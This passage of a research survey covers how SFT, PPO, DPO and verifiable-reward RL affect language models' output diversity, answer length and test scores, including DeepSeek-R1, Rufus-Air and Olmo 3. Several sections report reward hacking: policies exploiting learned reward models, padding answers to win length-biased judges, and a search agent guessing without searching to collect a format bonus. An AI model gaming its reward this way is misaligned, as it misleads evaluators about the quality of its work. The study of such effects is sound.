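| Contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The PPO model's answers to the same prompt hardly varied. LLaMA 7B's answers to the same prompt also became much less varied in wording and meaning, though not in how much they contradicted one another. Across prompts, LLaMA's PPO model was slightly less varied than its SFT model, which Kirk and colleagues take as evidence of "mode collapse", a drift towards one style whatever the input. That evidence is weak, because in the OPT models the difference across prompts was clear at 125 million parameters but had disappeared at 6.7 billion. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful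 loss of variety within or across prompts, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to as much as 1.0, quality generally fell and so did variety within a prompt. PPO's objective can't explain this result, because its exact optimum moves towards the SFT model as the coefficient grows, which should preserve variety. The cause is probably something in the way PPO approaches that optimum.

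These experiments compare PPO with SFT, and so leave out what SFT had already removed. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) covers that earlier step too, using the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that includes this work, defines it as

$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

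where $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's whole answer $Y_{1:N}$ to prompt $x$, and $N$ is the answer's length in tokens. If the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, $B$ is 2. If one of the two has a probability of 90%, $B$ is 1.38, because the second option hardly counts.

Base models usually have a branching factor two to five times that of their post-trained versions. At the start of an answer the difference can be tenfold, for example 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the post-trained one. This helps explain Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that random sampling harms post-trained models less. On science and mathematics questions, sampling more randomly cut the accuracy of the Llama 3 70B base model from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of the instruction-tuned version only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

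OLMo 2 has public checkpoints from each stage, so the researchers could measure the reduction from SFT and DPO separately. On a story-writing task, SFT lowered the 7B model's branching factor by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a public set of checkpoints from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO each lowered it further to 2.17.

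Either SFT or RLHF can be the main cause of repetitiveness, depending on the model. The stage that reduced variety more differed between two sizes of OLMo 2 trained with nearly the same recipe. Size may not be the reason, because each model also had its own preference data, and the comparison used only one writing task. Showing that one stage is responsible for lost variety requires measuring at least the base, SFT and final models on the same task.

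The large PPO effect that Kirk and colleagues found and the small effect in the third case need not conflict either. The branching factor counts choices between tokens, so two phrasings of one idea count as different. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of token predictions and the variety of finished answers differently.

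How the preference stage gets its data may also matter. In the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF checkpoints, iterative DPO preserved more variety than ordinary DPO or PPO. *LLM Probability Concentration* suggests that this is because iterative DPO trains on fresh answers from the updated model, which expose it to more of the possible solutions. But PPO also trains on fresh answers and preserved no more variety than ordinary DPO, so that can't be the full explanation.

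### How much of the gain is length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether PPO improves answers or mainly lengthens them. They trained LLaMA 7B models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (general questions, judged by people), Stack (technical questions, judged by Stack Exchange votes) and RLCD (conversations with AI-generated preferences).

The researchers sorted the answers from before and after PPO into 20-token length groups and compared rewards within each group. Suppose short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1. If PPO raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises by 0.6, but the gain within each length group is zero.

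The table shows the real gains, followed by win rates over the SFT model from a panel of AI judges. Average answer lengths, in tokens, are in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward from PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| SFT model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
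| PPO rewarded only for length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward from PPO came from longer answers. This estimate is rough because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the gain at equal length was still only 15% of the total. On Stack, longer answers accounted for only about half of the gain, perhaps because the SFT answers were already near the length limit.

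The second experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. This worked about as well as the reward model on all three datasets. The judges responded to more than length, though, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight SFT answers (last row) was longer than the answers from length-only PPO but won far less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty pushed the policy towards fuller, more descriptive answers, since padding and repetition would have moved it too far from the SFT model. Without the penalty, length-only PPO won just 51% on RLCD despite writing much longer answers.

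The result is therefore stronger evidence against the reward models than against PPO. The policy learned little more from a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons than from a target length. The preference data favoured longer answers only modestly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models exaggerated this bias, and on WebGPT the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question was 0.72.

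Correcting the reward model's length bias is possible but unreliable. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model, and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On the WebGPT data, the same method produced a reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) added a separate component to the reward model to capture the length bias. This lowered the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one built on LLaMA.

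### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluators can also correct for length when they score the finished models. AlpacaEval 2 uses a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from which models wrote the answers, the difference in answer length, and how hard the prompt is. It then sets the length difference to zero and predicts the choices again. In a simplified example, if a model has an advantage of 0.1 log-odds from quality and 0.3 from length, its raw win rate is $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%, and its length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52%.

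The length correction can remove some of the real advantage of longer answers along with the bias, because some of them win by containing more useful information. It also doesn't correct for the judge's other preferences, such as for lists or a confident tone.

Several findings about the stages come from comparisons with no such correction:

| Finding | Judge | Length taken into account? |
|---|---|---|
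| InstructGPT beats its SFT model | Contractors | No |
| PPO beats SFT in AlpacaFarm | Crowdworkers | No, and PPO's answers were much longer |
| PPO copes better than SFT with requests in several steps | GPT-4 | No, and it used the same AlpacaFarm models |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers does as well as SFT and DPO | GPT-4 | No |
| PPO beats SFT on summaries with Pythia 6.9B | GPT-3.5 | Yes, PPO led at every length |
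| DPO adds most of the helpfulness gained after SFT in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 | AI judge | Yes, with AlpacaEval 2's correction |

The last two rows make it unlikely that preference training only teaches models to write more. The uncorrected rows can't show precisely how much SFT and the preference stage each contribute, because the stage that lengthens answers most will look better than it is.

Automatically scored tests avoid the judge's bias towards long answers, but some, such as the reading tests used to measure InstructGPT's alignment tax, favour short ones.

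## What does RLHF add when programs can check the answers?

Where a program can check the answers, RLHF aimed at helpfulness adds little accuracy, but it still greatly improves conversation and writing. In the detailed stage-by-stage records for DeepSeek's R1 and Amazon's Rufus-Air, the stage with a learned preference reward raised scores on open-ended requests by 6 to 26 points and barely changed scores in mathematics.

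### A check in place of a reward model

RLVR uses the same loop as InstructGPT's last stage, but a program scores the answers instead of a reward model, usually giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the answers that GRPO samples for a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Developers therefore try to remove problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.

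A policy can also train for longer against a program that checks answers than against a learned reward, as Shen and colleagues' runs showed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, gives two reasons for avoiding learned reward models in reasoning tasks: policies learn to exploit them in long runs, and retraining them takes substantial resources. The *Olmo 3* team dropped the KL penalty, which InstructGPT had needed, from its reinforcement learning stage and saw no over-optimisation or instability.

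### Reinforcement learning without SFT

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by running GRPO directly on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no demonstrations. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was marked off in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a selective American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write much longer answers and recheck its reasoning.

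Those answers were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek therefore restored SFT and preference rewards for its main model, R1. In the table, R1-Zero is a separate model and the other columns are successive stages of R1. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, uses an AI judge to compare answers to open-ended requests.

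| Test | R1-Zero | R1: first SFT | Reasoning RL | Second SFT | Final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

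The first SFT stage used only a few thousand examples, yet it took the base model about 70% of the way to R1-Zero's AIME score. The examples were R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and another model had rewritten to be readable. SFT needed so few examples because reinforcement learning had already found the solutions. The second SFT stage used about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 200,000 were unrelated to reasoning.

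Reasoning RL added 15 points on AIME but lowered the Arena-Hard score. The final stage added only 1.7 points on AIME, but 25.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. The final stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training against them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

Most of that last jump probably came from the preference rewards, because reasoning RL had raised scores on the same tests only a little. But general prompts entered training at the same time as the preference rewards, and the table has no score from just before then, so the prompts may account for some of the gain. DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the 66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness, using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so R1 may have learned to write answers that score well with that kind of judge.

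Making R1 more readable may have reduced its accuracy. R1-Zero scores higher than the finished R1 on GPQA, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scores 88.1 to R1's 78.8. DeepSeek also found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made it slightly less accurate.

### Rufus-Air, stage by stage

In *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues describe a longer recipe developed at Amazon. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. They then ran SFT, six stages of reinforcement learning with mostly checkable rewards, and finally RLHF. They hired no annotators, so "RLHF" here means training against a public reward model.

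| Stage | Examples or prompts | Source of the reward | Scores before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.01 million | – | Against the official release: IFEval +5.3, IFBench +24.2, AIME 2025 +6.6, AIME 2026 +3.5, GPQA −5.7 |
| Reasoning RL | 121,161 | Answer checkers | GPQA 68.2 to 73.5; AIME 2025 90.8 to 88.0; AIME 2026 90.0 to 87.4 |
| Coding RL | 29,405 | Program tests | LiveCodeBench 68.6 to 75.9 |
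| Instruction-following RL | about 27,000 | Programs and an AI judge | IFEval 90.5 to 94.5; IFBench 63.8 to 77.8; Multi-challenge 31.1 to 55.8 |
| General agent | about 2,000 | Check of the final database | MCP-Atlas 35.0 to 42.8; Tau2-Retail 74.0 to 83.8 |
| Coding agent | about 4,000 | Program tests | Terminal-Bench 38.8 to 40.2; SWE-bench Verified 65.6 to 67.8 |
| Search agent | about 2,200 | AI judge with the known answer | BrowseComp 34.2 to 37.2; Seal-0 48.6 to 54.0; HLE-Verified 47.7 to 51.1 |
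| RLHF | 75,815 | Learned reward model | Arena-Hard hard prompts 83.1 to 89.1; creative writing 38.6 to 53.0 |

IFBench is similar to IFEval but harder. Multi-challenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation. The tests in the agent rows involve using tools, writing software and searching the web.

SFT did far more here than teach a format. The SFT model beat the developer's official release on four of five tests, even though that release had also gone through reinforcement learning. SFT was also the largest expense that Chang and colleagues could account for, whereas InstructGPT's PPO took twelve times as much compute as its SFT. Much of the spending on SFT was unnecessary, because test scores stopped improving during the first of three passes over the data. The team continued from a checkpoint saved about halfway through.

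For RLHF, the policy answered prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored the answers. The team subtracted points for answers that were too long, because the earlier stages had made answers longer without making them more useful. Scores on the other tests the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points, so RLHF caused no visible alignment tax.

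The choice of prompts mattered a great deal. Training on the Anthropic prompts before filtering out examples with missing or broken answers made the model worse at coding and following instructions. HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, contained requests that the reward model could not score reliably, and training on it harmed scientific reasoning. Prompts with complex constraints failed because the reward model could not score them reliably either. The team ended up using RLHF only where it trusted the reward model, which excluded much of what the earlier stages had taught.

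Even after a gain of 14.4 points, Rufus-Air scores 53.0 on creative writing, below the official release's 60.3. Both models share a base model, so the base can't explain the gap. The team had not tried a reward model suited to style. It also has no creative writing score from before the search stage, so it is unclear whether the earlier stages damaged the model's writing or it was never good.

The table records one sequence of training, so it can't show what would have happened if the team had left out a stage. Without reasoning RL, for example, the later coding stage might have gained more, or it might have failed. Chang and colleagues report that in one informal test of this kind, instruction-following RL worked better after reasoning RL than straight after SFT.

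Later stages can also reverse a gain. The SWE-bench Verified score rose from 65.6 to 67.8 in the coding agent stage, but was back to 65.6 in the finished model. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, since two runs of AIME 2025 on the same checkpoint differed by 4.6 points.

### Why the learned reward comes last

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last to limit how long the policy trains against a reward it can exploit, but moving a stage to the end doesn't shorten it. It does stop later stages from building on bad habits learned during RLHF or undoing the improvement in style.

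Olmo 3 ran DPO before reinforcement learning (RL), and its results show that this second risk is real. The Think models reason at length before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RL, and the 32B Think model has a fourth score from a longer RL run.

| Olmo 3 model | AIME 2025 | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
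| Think 7B | 57.6, 62.7, 64.6 | 43.9, 50.6, 52.1 | 77.9, 75.9, 88.2 | 65.8, 67.7, 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 66.2, 70.7, 72.5, 78.1 | 69.1, 78.6, 74.2, 69.1 | 83.9, 80.6, 89.0, 93.8 | 64.8, 65.3, 68.8, 83.6 |
| Instruct 7B | 7.2, 20.4, 32.5 | 21.8, 43.3, 40.9 | 81.7, 82.0, 85.6 | 89.5, 89.9, 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 8.2, 23.3, 57.9 | 42.2, 69.7, 59.8 | 87.7, 87.3, 88.8 | 92.1, 88.9, 89.5 |

DPO improved AlpacaEval 2 scores for all four models, and RL then lowered them for three. In the 32B Think model, extending RL from 750 to 2,300 steps erased what remained of DPO's gain, while AIME and IFEval scores kept rising. The gain disappeared even though about a fifth of the RL prompts were general requests that an AI judge scored. *Olmo 3* found in a smaller experiment that mixing in such requests protected chat quality, but that protection may not last through a long run.

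Safety followed a different pattern. The longer RL run raised the 32B Think model's safety score by almost 15 points, although its training data had no safety category. Both Instruct models scored lower on safety after RL than after SFT, as all the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models had.

The boundary between checkable and learned rewards is blurry. Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage came early even though it used an AI judge, because the judge answered narrow questions, such as whether a reply avoided shellfish for a user with an allergy. When the team also had the judge reward optional extras, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers to cover as many as possible. Simple rules can fail too. A small bonus for correctly formatted final answers taught the search agent to guess without searching.

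A noisy judge also changes which algorithm works best. GRPO usually divides by the spread of rewards in a group, so one answer that beats 15 tied ones gets an advantage of 3.75 whether its lead is 0.1 or 1.0. A small grading error then has as much influence as a real success. Chang and colleagues left out the division for their search agent, and that version scored higher than the version with it at every matching test during training.

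Other developers also put preference or general training late in the process. Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). GLM-5's training ends with a general stage after reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks, as Lambert and Timbers describe in their survey.

Many 2026 recipes, including those for Xiaomi's MiMo Flash V2, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, first train several specialist models. A single student model then writes its own answers and learns to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities. Lambert and Timbers explain that combining many skills in one reinforcement learning run eventually makes some of them worse. These recipes have no single sequence of stages to measure. Preference training can be part of training one or more of the specialists,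 so a table of stages would not show what it contributes.

### Removing DPO, RLVR or both

The Olmo team did run a small ablation on its 7B Think model. The scores are averages over ten tests with checkable answers.

| | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points with it, so the model mostly learned different things from the two stages. The gains overlapped more on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, where DPO alone added 5.1 points, RLVR alone added 4.8, and both together added only 6.6. Each result comes from a single run.

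Preference training can therefore improve accuracy on checkable tasks. However, the pairs contrasted answers from a strong and a weak Qwen3 model, and nobody had chosen between them for helpfulness or tone, so this was not RLHF in the usual sense.

The team also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model, without SFT or DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists six of these RL-Zero models, trained separately on mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks. Unlike DeepSeek, the Olmo team published its pretraining data, so other researchers can check what the model had already been trained on.

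Both projects' base models had already been trained on worked answers. The Olmo team deliberately added instructions and reasoning examples near the end of pretraining, and DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages that included many answers by OpenAI's models. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to reason without a separate SFT stage, but not that it can do so without examples.

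### When random rewards work

A gain from RLVR does not prove that the policy learned from the check. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right. The table shows how much each one raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
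|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreeing with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| Using the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, uninformative rewards often produced no gain.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts with a probability of 90% has an upper boundary of 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping can therefore limit how far the token's probability falls but not how far it rises, so random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most often.

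Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems in Python-like code, without running it, and its answers tend to be better when it does. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing such code from 65% to over 90%, because clipping amplified the existing habit. Clipping can't help a model in this way if the model has no useful habit to amplify.

Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results like these to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate memorised answers. The second paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a model that had improved in any other way would also correctly answer questions it used to get wrong.

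*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping mainly make the model more certain of its choices. It also replies that the problems it used for training do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. But the model could still have seen the test questions before, so memorisation may still explain part of the gain on MATH-500.

The starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported much lower scores for the models before that training than Qwen's developers or standard evaluations did. Better prompts and sampling settings could have produced some of the improvement without further training. These explanations can all be true, and each depends on the particular model or how researchers tested it.

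A result from Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence about a training method, and many comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning have used Qwen 2.5. The gains in mathematics from RLVR on all seven Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 models are stronger evidence, because random rewards often fail on models closely related to these. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including a run with random rewards, which would show how much of a gain depends on checking the answers.
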